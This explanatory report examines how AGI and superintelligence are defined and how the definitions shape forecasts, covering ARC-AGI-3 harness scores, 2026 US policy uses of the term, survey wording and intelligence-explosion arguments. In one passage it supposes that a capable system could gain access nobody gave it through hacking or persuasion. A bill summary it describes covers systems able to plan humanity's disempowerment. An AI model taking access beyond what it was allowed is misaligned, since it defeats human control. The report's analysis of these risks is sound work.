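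A million copies running at ten times human speed would do as much thinking as ten million people. UNESCO's 2021 Science Report counted almost nine million full-time equivalent researchers worldwide, so even the low end of Amodei's figures roughly matches the entire research workforce and puts his "country of geniuses" well above any single organisation. How much it discovered would also depend on laboratories and chips, and copying the model doesn't add more of either.

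The highest threshold is humanity as a whole. Bostrom reserves the term "strong superintelligence" for a system vastly beyond the combined intellectual capacity of everyone now alive. The lowest threshold is far below this. A system could meet it by narrowly beating every individual, but if its owner could afford to run only one copy at human speed, it would add just one outstanding worker to a world of eight billion people.

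### The gap between AGI and superintelligence

The interval between AGI and superintelligence may be short or may not exist, because the abilities of AI systems are so uneven. If AGI means matching people at everything, it arrives when the system's weakest ability reaches human level, and by then its other abilities may be far above that level. Suppose a person scores 1 on every ability, while an AI system scores 1/8 on its weakest and 4 on its strongest. If all the system's scores double every year, then after three years it scores 1 on its weakest ability and 32 on its strongest, so it is already far better than people at most things when it becomes an AGI.

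Under some definitions, a system could even become superintelligent before it becomes an AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues require full marks on all ten of their abilities for AGI, whereas Bostrom requires a large lead in only "virtually all" fields for superintelligence. A system that was far ahead of everyone in nearly every field but slightly below par at, say, auditory processing could meet Bostrom's definition but not theirs. Definitions that set AGI at the level of the median professional leave a wider gap between AGI and superintelligence. In *Levels of AGI*, two levels separate "Competent" from "Superhuman".

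The argument on the other side is that weak abilities hold back the whole system. Take a project with ten steps, all of which have to go right. A person who gets each step right 95% of the time completes about 60% of such projects. An AI system that gets nine steps right 99.9% of the time and the tenth only 60% of the time completes about 59%:

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60 \qquad\qquad 0.999^{9} \times 0.60 \approx 0.59$$

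The AI system has gained nothing from being superhuman at nine of the ten steps. This is a good reason to expect AGI to take longer than a system's best results suggest, but a weaker reason to expect a long gap between AGI and superintelligence. Once the system matches the human success rate of 95% on the tenth step, its strengths on the other nine let it complete about 94% of projects.

The system's weakest ability still limits it, since it cannot complete more than 95% of projects until it surpasses people at the tenth step too. The weakest ability also limits speed. If a person spends a quarter of a project on one step and the system is no faster at that step, it can finish the project at most four times as fast, even if it does everything else instantly. A system that has just become an AGI could therefore score far above human level on most tests but be only a few times as productive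 as a person on projects that depend on its weakest ability.

Games provide some evidence of how long AI takes to pass through the human range in a single ability. In 1967, the chess program Mac Hack played in tournaments at the level of a modest amateur. Thirty years later, Deep Blue became the first computer to beat the world champion in a match. In Go, AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015 and the world's top-ranked player in May 2017. The two intervals are not directly comparable, because AlphaGo started from a much higher level than Mac Hack, but they show that a program that has reached human level may be decades away from beating the best human player or already close to it.

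### Measurement without a human baseline

Most tests of AI compare it with people. METR's time horizon is the clearest example, because it measures tasks by how long they take people and so can't cover tasks that no person can do. The method becomes very slow long before that point, because timing someone on a year-long project takes a year.

Chess solved this problem by having the players compete with one another. In the Elo rating system, a player rated *d* points above an opponent can expect to score

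$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

points per game, with half a point for a draw. A program rated 800 points above the world champion should score about 99 points in 100 games. A second program, 800 points better still, would take about 99 of 100 from the first. Against the champion both would win almost every game, so a test with a human opponent could hardly tell them apart, but games between the programs easily could.

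This works because the rules of chess determine who has won. Some other fields have a similar check. Software can verify a mathematical proof that no person could have found, and anyone can compare a weather forecast with the weather. Advice on running a central bank has no such check, because nobody can observe what would have happened under a different policy. If the advice goes beyond what the best economists understand, they may not be able to tell a brilliant plan from a persuasive bad one.

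Some tasks also leave no room to improve on human performance. A careful ten-year-old can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so even a superintelligence could not beat the child. The more everyday tasks are like this, the less a superintelligence would stand out.

### Intelligence or power?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that AI can far surpass people at chess but that few real-world tasks leave as much room for improvement. They think that in many fields most of the remaining error comes from chance, and people are already close to the achievable limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections.

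Narayanan and Kapoor's larger objection is that people should worry about power, meaning the ability to change the world, rather than intelligence. Human brains have changed little since prehistoric times, but people today can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge, tools and institutions. By that standard, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with their ancestors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep growing, and they would prevent a loss of human control mainly by limiting the power that AI systems acquire, however intelligent those systems are.

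Distinguishing a system's capability from its power is useful, and definitions based on test scores don't do it. A brilliant system can do very little if it has no network access and nobody acts on its advice, while a crude program that controls a dam can flood a town. But capability can lead to power. Owners have an incentive to give their most capable systems the most access, because those systems are most useful when they have it, and a system that is good enough at hacking or persuasion might obtain access that nobody gave it. Capability therefore partly determines how hard it is to limit a system's power.

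### Official uses since September 2026

A bill in the US Congress defines superintelligence by both capability and power. On 3 September 2026, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced that he and Representative Greg Casar would propose a permanent ban on it. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is closer to AGI than to Bostrom's idea of superintelligence. It also includes a test of power, covering systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. By 23 September, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, the sponsors had raised the capability test to AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains", still without requiring a particular margin. Both versions of the bill, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, went to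 committees and neither has become law, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

The executive branch has given the term a different meaning. On 22 September President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) describes this as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art.

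Trump made the change official on 29 September with Executive Order 14434, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, reports, websites and other non-statutory documents. The order's full text, reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, defines the new term in Section 3 as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. That legal definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. A program that recommends films therefore counts as super intelligence in a federal report, although it is not a candidate for AGI.

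The order has little immediate legal effect. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the order changes no statute, places no obligations on private parties and contains no penalties. The order gives the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a statutory definition that reflects the capabilities of frontier systems. It does not require anyone to publish the proposal, and only Congress could adopt it.

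On the same day, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists its four voluntary commitments: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. The commitments apply to companies "training and deploying frontier models", according to text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), so they can cover a company that is not close to building a superintelligence.

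The same wording has entered diplomacy. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet on the September summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, which announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for reporting "SI incidents". The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term, but China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The American name does not limit the talks to systems beyond human level.

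On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It also includes the vice-president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). In late November Trump claimed that the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. He did not explain who would have to use it (IBTimes UK, *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*).

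## Does the definition decide whether and when AGI arrives?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, and people immediately disagreed about whether it was AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that it might mark the start of the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC puzzles, recorded its highest scores ever for Astra but did not call it AGI.

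### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. ARC Prize first tested the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve all of them. For each level, it recorded how many actions the median successful player took, so it can check how much experience a model needs as well as whether the model wins.

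ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two headline scores for the model on the games that ARC Prize does not publish, 62.7% and 99.9%. Each score comes from a different harness, the software that connects a model to a test and determines how much of its earlier work the model can still use.

With the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes down and loses its other reasoning between requests. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These features carry the model's hidden reasoning over from one request to the next and compress the conversation when it grows too long, a process called compaction. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

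| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---:|---:|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra scored 34 points more with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The best Provider Adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000. The score gap suggests that losing track of its earlier work held Astra back much more than a lack of thinking time did. OpenAI had found the same problem in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model got past the first level with the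 official harness. Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI let it retain its reasoning and turned on compaction.

Both scores can be defended. People who play these games remember what they did a minute ago without writing it down, so the Standard harness gives the model a handicap that the human players did not have. But every company's model has the same handicap, which makes comparisons fair, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Many news reports mixed the two harnesses by comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which was a Standard score. The Next Web admitted doing this. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

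Astra also learned efficiently. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to continue to distinguish people from AI. In OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize described the result as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

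ARC Prize still does not call Astra AGI, because it defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Mastering ARC-AGI-3 is necessary to meet that definition but does not prove that a system meets it. Unlike a shop or a research project, the games have fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. ARC Prize said when it launched the test that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard after seeing the result.

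### Is AGI already here?

The best-known academic case that AGI already exists came out seven months before Astra. In the *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" there are now artificial systems that are generally intelligent. The four authors, from the University of California, San Diego, work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science.

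Their argument starts from how people judge one another. Everyone accepts that ordinary adults have general intelligence, although no adult can do everything and all make mistakes. A fair standard for machines can therefore require only real competence in many different fields, not perfection, mastery of every subject or a humanlike way of thinking. Current models have that competence in languages, mathematics, science and programming, so they qualify as generally intelligent by the standard people apply to themselves.

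The comment also appeals to Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether a machine could pass for a person in a written conversation. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, presents the comment as an answer to that question. In a 2025 experiment by Jones and Bergen, participants chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, which was instructed to adopt a particular personality. Participants took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.

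Chen and colleagues are right that many people require more of machines than of one another, but it is fair to test a machine for abilities that one can safely take for granted in a person. A short test reveals more about a person than about a machine. Someone who can explain a proof and write a decent essay can almost certainly also remember last week's meeting and learn a new job in a few months, so an examiner does not need to check. An AI system can have some of these abilities without the others, as GPT-5's uneven cognitive profile shows.

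The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) agrees that AI can do many of the smart things people do, in more than one field. It disputes some details of the argument but objects more to the question, and it notes that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The change matters because general intelligence can be a matter of degree, and a child has it. Forecasters usually use "AGI" to mean a threshold with large consequences, such as AI that can take over most office work. One can accept that current models have general intelligence without thinking they have crossed such a threshold.

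The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is the most prominent critic of claims that AGI has arrived. In 2022 he described AGI as flexible, general intelligence that is at least about as resourceful and reliable as a human's. He is also one of the many co-authors of the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, which makes long-term memory a requirement for AGI. In September 2026 Expansión reported that he disputed the claim that Astra was AGI. Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 are consistent with his view, because a model that needs special software to keep track of a single game may still be unable to learn from months of work. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably count compaction among their "capability contortions".

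In early October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers, giving them all the same definition of AGI, a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% answered that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 3.9% thought it impossible. About half thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough, and about 6% said that superintelligence already exists. The sample is small, and "a wide range" and "well-trained" are open to interpretation.

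Whether AGI has arrived therefore depends mostly on the definition. It had arrived by February 2026 by the standard of Chen and colleagues, but nobody has shown that it meets the standards of ARC Prize or of Hendrycks and colleagues. The two sides agree about most of what the models can do, but they disagree on one factual question: how well present systems would handle long, messy work that requires them to keep learning.

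### One system, five definitions

An imagined system shows the differences. It works without supervision but has no body, so it can't do physical work, which accounts for 40% of all wages. On 70% of non-physical work, measured by wages, it does better than 60% of the people trained for that work. On the other 30%, mostly projects that last for months, it does worse than a beginner because it forgets everything at the end of each session. It gets full marks on nine of the ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, and zero on the tenth, long-term memory storage.

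Four of the five definitions in the table appeared earlier in this report. The fifth comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a June 2026 survey report. It requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Definition | Is the system AGI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | It is competent in many fields, and gaps are allowed |
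| *Levels of AGI*, "Competent" level | Yes | It is above the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No | It scores 90%, and AGI requires 100% |
| OpenAI's Charter | Depends on whether physical work counts | It outperforms people at 70% of non-physical work but only 42% of all work |
| Forecasting Research Institute | No | It fails at long projects and does not reach the 90th percentile |

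*Levels of AGI* also expects a general system to learn new skills, so the verdict for that framework assumes that learning within one session is enough. People earn 60% of wages from non-physical work, and 70% of that share gives the 42% figure.

If the system also gains a working long-term memory and does the remaining 30% of non-physical work as well as it does the rest, it meets Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI. It also meets the Charter's definition even if physical work counts, because it now outperforms people at 60% of all work. It still fails the Forecasting Research Institute's test, which requires it to outperform 90% of professionals, because it outperforms only 60%. Two forecasters could agree on the date of each improvement and still give very different dates for AGI if they use different definitions.

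### Two wordings, decades apart

AI Impacts, a research organisation, has unintentionally provided the best evidence of how much wording affects forecasts. Since 2016 it has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in 2026, reports its latest results, but the researchers answered in December 2024, before GPT-5 and later models were released.

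The surveys describe human-level AI in two ways. AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour is the point at which people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern what is possible, so neither requires companies to have replaced anyone. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast for each reaches a 50% chance.

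| Survey | Respondents in total | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The gap was there in the first survey, in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the results, put full automation 122 years away. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task, they can do every occupation. On a literal reading, full automation cannot come later than high-level machine intelligence, and it might come earlier, because some tasks are not part of any job. It therefore makes little sense to conclude from the later date that researchers regard full automation as the harder achievement.

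*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reproduces results showing that some participants answered the question about machine intelligence and others the question about automation, so the gap also does not come from individuals contradicting themselves. Both groups came from the same pool of researchers, so different beliefs about AI are unlikely to explain a gap of several decades. More likely, the participants thought of different things when they read the two questions. "Every task" may suggest a list of tests, while "any occupation" may suggest nurses, judges and priests, and perhaps also laws, and customers who prefer a human.

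That explanation is only a guess. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey, researchers at AI Impacts do not know why the gap is so large, though they think the different definitions and question formats may contribute. Whatever the cause, a 50% date from one of these questions does not directly measure what the researchers surveyed believe about the future, because the same community would have given a date decades away from it in response to the other wording.

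The calculation also adds some uncertainty. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance by 2030. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and then combine the curves into one forecast. Both steps require judgement. Three points do little to constrain the curve beyond the last one, where many of the late dates for full automation lie.

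The survey results also depend on who answers. For the latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 of them. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to compile its list. If these researchers expect faster progress than others do, the survey's dates are later than the whole field's would be.

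### What the forecasting questions ask for

Forecasting platforms try to avoid vague wording by publishing criteria for when an event has happened. Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many volunteers, has run two well-known questions on AGI since 2020. The "weakly general AI" question requires a single system that can do four things:

- pass a text-only Turing test;
- score at least 90% on a test of common sense in which the solver works out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to;
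- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions exam, with fewer than ten such exams in its training data;
- learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 of its rooms within 100 hours of play.

The system must also be able to explain what it is doing, so that a bundle of four separate programs can't qualify. The question called "first general AI system" has harder criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, against judges trying to expose it. It must do very well on a broad test of knowledge, with no weak subject, and solve at least 90% of a set of programming problems at the first attempt. It must also control a robot that can assemble a complicated model car from the instructions.

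On 26 July 2026 the median forecast was August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the first general system. About 1,800 people had answered the first question and 1,900 the second. Neither date is conditional on AGI ever arriving. Forecasters who doubt that it will arrive can put some of their probability after the last date in the range, which makes the median later.

These criteria are much clearer than "most economically valuable work", but they measure something else. A system could meet all the criteria for weakly general AI and still be unable to hold any job. Another could do every office job but fail to qualify as the first general system because it cannot build the car. The SAT condition is hard to verify because developers train modern models on much of the internet, where old exams are easy to find. A capable model might fail to qualify because nobody could show that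 it had seen fewer than ten of them.

The requirement that a robot assemble a model car may also explain why the later date has hardly moved. 80,000 Hours' *What happened with AI in 2024?* gave the Metaculus forecast for the first general system as 2031. By July 2026, after rapid progress in language models, the forecast date was more than a year later. If forecasters see the model car as the main obstacle, better coding and mathematics would not change their forecast much.

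In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in predicting world events, about AI that meets its 90th-percentile standard. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

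The condition makes the dates look earlier than they are. Someone who held both of the median expert's views would give only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050:

$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$$

That person's overall chance would reach 50% only when the conditional forecast reached 62.5%, some time after 2050. The Metaculus dates need no such adjustment, so comparing 2032 directly with 2050 understates the gap between the two groups.

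The question also depends on what panellists will say, which may differ from what AI will be able to do. In the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, critics raised this problem with an earlier question from the same panel. The institute had asked experts to predict how many panellists would later choose each of several scenarios as the best description of AI in 2030, but it reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves. It has since corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the "rapid" scenario. That is different from a 23% chance of rapid progress, because every expert could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of panellists to choose "rapid".

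### Words or the world?

Placed side by side, the published medians extend over 70 years.

| Forecast | What has to be possible | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Four tests, including a video game | 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Harder tests, including a robot that builds a model car | 2032 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
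| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 2098 |

Much of this range comes from how the questions are worded. The range shrinks from 70 years to 22 without the question about occupations, which was answered by the same pool of researchers as the question about tasks. The two Metaculus dates probably also differ by four years mainly because of their criteria, since similar numbers of people answered both questions on the same website at the same time.

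Wording cannot explain all of the difference between forecasts. "Every task" includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, so it is in most ways a stricter standard than the Forecasting Research Institute's. Yet AI researchers gave it an earlier date than the institute's experts gave theirs, even though the researchers answered more than a year earlier and had seen much weaker models. If only the definitions differed, the stricter standard should have the later date. Either the two groups expect different things from AI or, as with the two questions from AI Impacts, people do not take the wording literally.

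Medians also hide the disagreement within each group. AI Impacts noted that individuals in its 2023 survey differed a lot even when they answered the same question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) found that disagreement between experts made up about half of the variation in forecasts on questions with fixed wording. The rest presumably reflects each expert's own uncertainty, which can be very large. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The middle half of this one person's forecast spans 18 years, even with the definition fixed.

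The same post gives even odds that it will take at least ten years to get from AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that actually does half of them. Someone with the same beliefs about the technology who defined AGI by its effect on employment, rather than by its capabilities, would therefore expect it about a decade later.

Nobody has measured how much of the disagreement over whether and when AGI will arrive comes from differing definitions. The evidence suggests that definitions account for most of the gap between the headline dates, so a common definition would make forecasts much easier to compare. It also suggests that forecasters who shared a definition would still be decades apart, because of real disagreement and uncertainty about AI.

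People still disagree about timing when a question doesn't mention AGI, and that disagreement can't be about what AGI means. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time, by METR's measure, on software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

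Anyone can also check forecasts like these once their dates have passed. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, with what had happened. He found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, though only slightly. Developments they predicted within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

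## Why would AI progress speed itself up?

The usual answer is that AI could improve AI, and that each improvement would make it better at doing so. I. J. Good gave the classic version of this argument in three sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). One of its steps does not follow, and later writers have tried to supply the missing reasoning in different ways.

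### Good's argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument has five steps. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good left the fourth implicit.

1. An ultraintelligent machine would be far better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
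3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. There would therefore be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 is reasonable if people designed the first such machine. A machine that is better than people at design should be able to improve on what people designed, including itself. But step 5 does not follow from step 4, because a machine that can design a better one need not do so at a rising rate. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of intelligence and takes a year to design its successor. Three things could happen next:

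- Each machine improves on the last by half as much as the one before did: 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%. The improvements never stop, but the score never reaches 122.
- Each machine is 10% better than the last and also takes a year to design its successor. The score passes 1,000 after 25 years, and the growth rate never changes.
- Each machine is 10% better and finishes its design work in 10% less time. The score passes 1,000 after a little over nine years, and growth keeps getting faster.

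Step 4 is true in all three cases, but progress speeds up only in the last. I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 and thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

### Proportionate gains

The best-known attempt to fill the gap is *The Singularity* (2010), by the philosopher David Chalmers. It distinguishes human-level AI from AI that is smarter than the smartest person, and both from superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond the smartest person as that person is beyond a mouse. Chalmers argues that human-level AI will arrive within centuries and that each of the other two will follow within decades, unless something like a war, a ban or a lack of interest prevents it.

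Getting from human-level AI to something smarter requires what David Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not produce geniuses. Likewise, a more accurate software copy of a human brain is no smarter than the original. Programs and learning algorithms are extendible because programmers can nearly always improve them.

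To get from there to superintelligence, Chalmers relies on a "proportionality thesis", the claim that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis rules out the case in which the gains keep halving. If every system can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th successor is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first system.

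Chalmers calls the thesis the most crucial assumption in his argument and supports it mainly with an example. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is small, yet it made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. The example is suggestive but weak, because Turing built on the work of other mathematicians and nobody knows how to express his advantage in intelligence as a percentage. Chalmers also concedes that if the thesis holds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first.

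Even if the thesis is true, each generation improves on the last by only a constant percentage. For progress to accelerate, the generations must also get shorter, so Chalmers adds that later systems would run on much faster hardware. He describes an extreme version, the "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985. Suppose that computer designers are programs running on the computers they improve, and that they need two years to double the computers' speed for the first time. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so speed would in theory become infinite within four years. Chalmers accepts that physical limits would stop this, but he doubts that human thinking is anywhere near those limits.

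### Returns on reinvestment

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats the missing step as an open problem about returns on investment. A system can use its thinking ability to get faster computers or better algorithms, which give it more thinking ability. The open problem is how much thinking ability it gains each time.

He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction grows if each generation of neutrons is larger than the last and dies out if each is smaller. In Fermi's reactor, each generation was 1.0006 times as large as the one before, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly only because a few neutrons came out late. With the same factor and no late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth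 of a second. The length of each round can therefore matter as much as the gain per round.

Yudkowsky did not claim that AI would behave like uranium. He used the reactor to distinguish three possibilities:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", returns are so poor that reinvestment adds almost nothing. Suppose that ability grows with the logarithm of effort, so that 1,000 units of work yield 3 units of ability. Adding those 3 units to the original effort raises the yield only to about 3.001.
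- In an "intelligence combustion", AI gradually takes over more of the world's intellectual work, and the whole economy grows faster. No single system gets far ahead.
- In an "intelligence explosion", a system rewrites its software or gets access to many more servers, and so improves a great deal before anyone has built a new chip factory.

Yudkowsky favoured the third possibility, partly because of human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so larger gains in intelligence do not seem to have required vastly more evolution. He called this summary "incredibly oversimplified". The evidence also concerns natural selection, and research could run into different difficulties.

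Chess somewhat supports the first possibility. Multiplying a chess program's computing power by a constant factor adds only a roughly constant number of Elo points. But this result also depends on the scale used to measure skill, because a steady rise in Elo points means exponential growth in the ratio of a player's expected score to the opponent's.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published a year later, expressed the same problem as a ratio:

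$$\text{rate of improvement in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

*Superintelligence 6*, an online reading guide to Bostrom's book, defines optimisation power as the effort that goes into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance as how hard it is to make the system smarter by applying effort. The speed of progress is the effort divided by the difficulty, so if effort triples while difficulty doubles, progress becomes 1.5 times as fast. An AI system that works on its own improvement adds more effort as it becomes more capable, but progress accelerates only if the difficulty rises more slowly than the effort, a condition missing from Good's argument. Depending on how the two change, Bostrom's transition from human level to superintelligence could take anything from minutes to centuries.

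The post *What is optimization power, formally?* objects that Bostrom defines optimisation power only through the other two terms. This is a problem for making predictions. If a system improves by 10 points a year, the effort could be 100 and the difficulty 10, or the effort could be 20 and the difficulty 2, and the two pairs could imply very different futures. The ratio is useful for stating a disagreement, but to settle one, people need to measure effort and difficulty separately.

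A commenter in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* also found the case for low recalcitrance weak. Bostrom had suggested that a new human-level AI might improve quickly by reading the internet or running on much more hardware. The commenter replied that developers would probably have used up these easy gains before reaching human level. So far that looks right, since companies already train models on much of the internet and use enormous numbers of chips.

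### A workforce that can be copied

The current version of the argument assumes only that AI can do the work of an AI researcher. The AI need not be a single machine that rewrites itself, or even be smarter than people. A person takes decades to educate and can work on only one problem at a time. Once a company has trained one automated researcher, it can run as many copies as its chips allow, each on a different problem, and better software can make each copy faster or cheaper to run.

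*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent statement of the argument. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern neural networks, as well as staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They describe a loop in which better AI enlarges the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI.

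They estimate the size of that workforce from the amount of text that models can produce. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one test of AI research skills, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, or roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing one figure by the other gives

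$$\frac{10^{13}}{5 \times 10^{5}} = 2 \times 10^{7}$$

or 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, so the range is from 2 million to 200 million, whereas the leading companies employ only thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would cost about as much to run as present models do. It also counts all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, which would leave none for customers.

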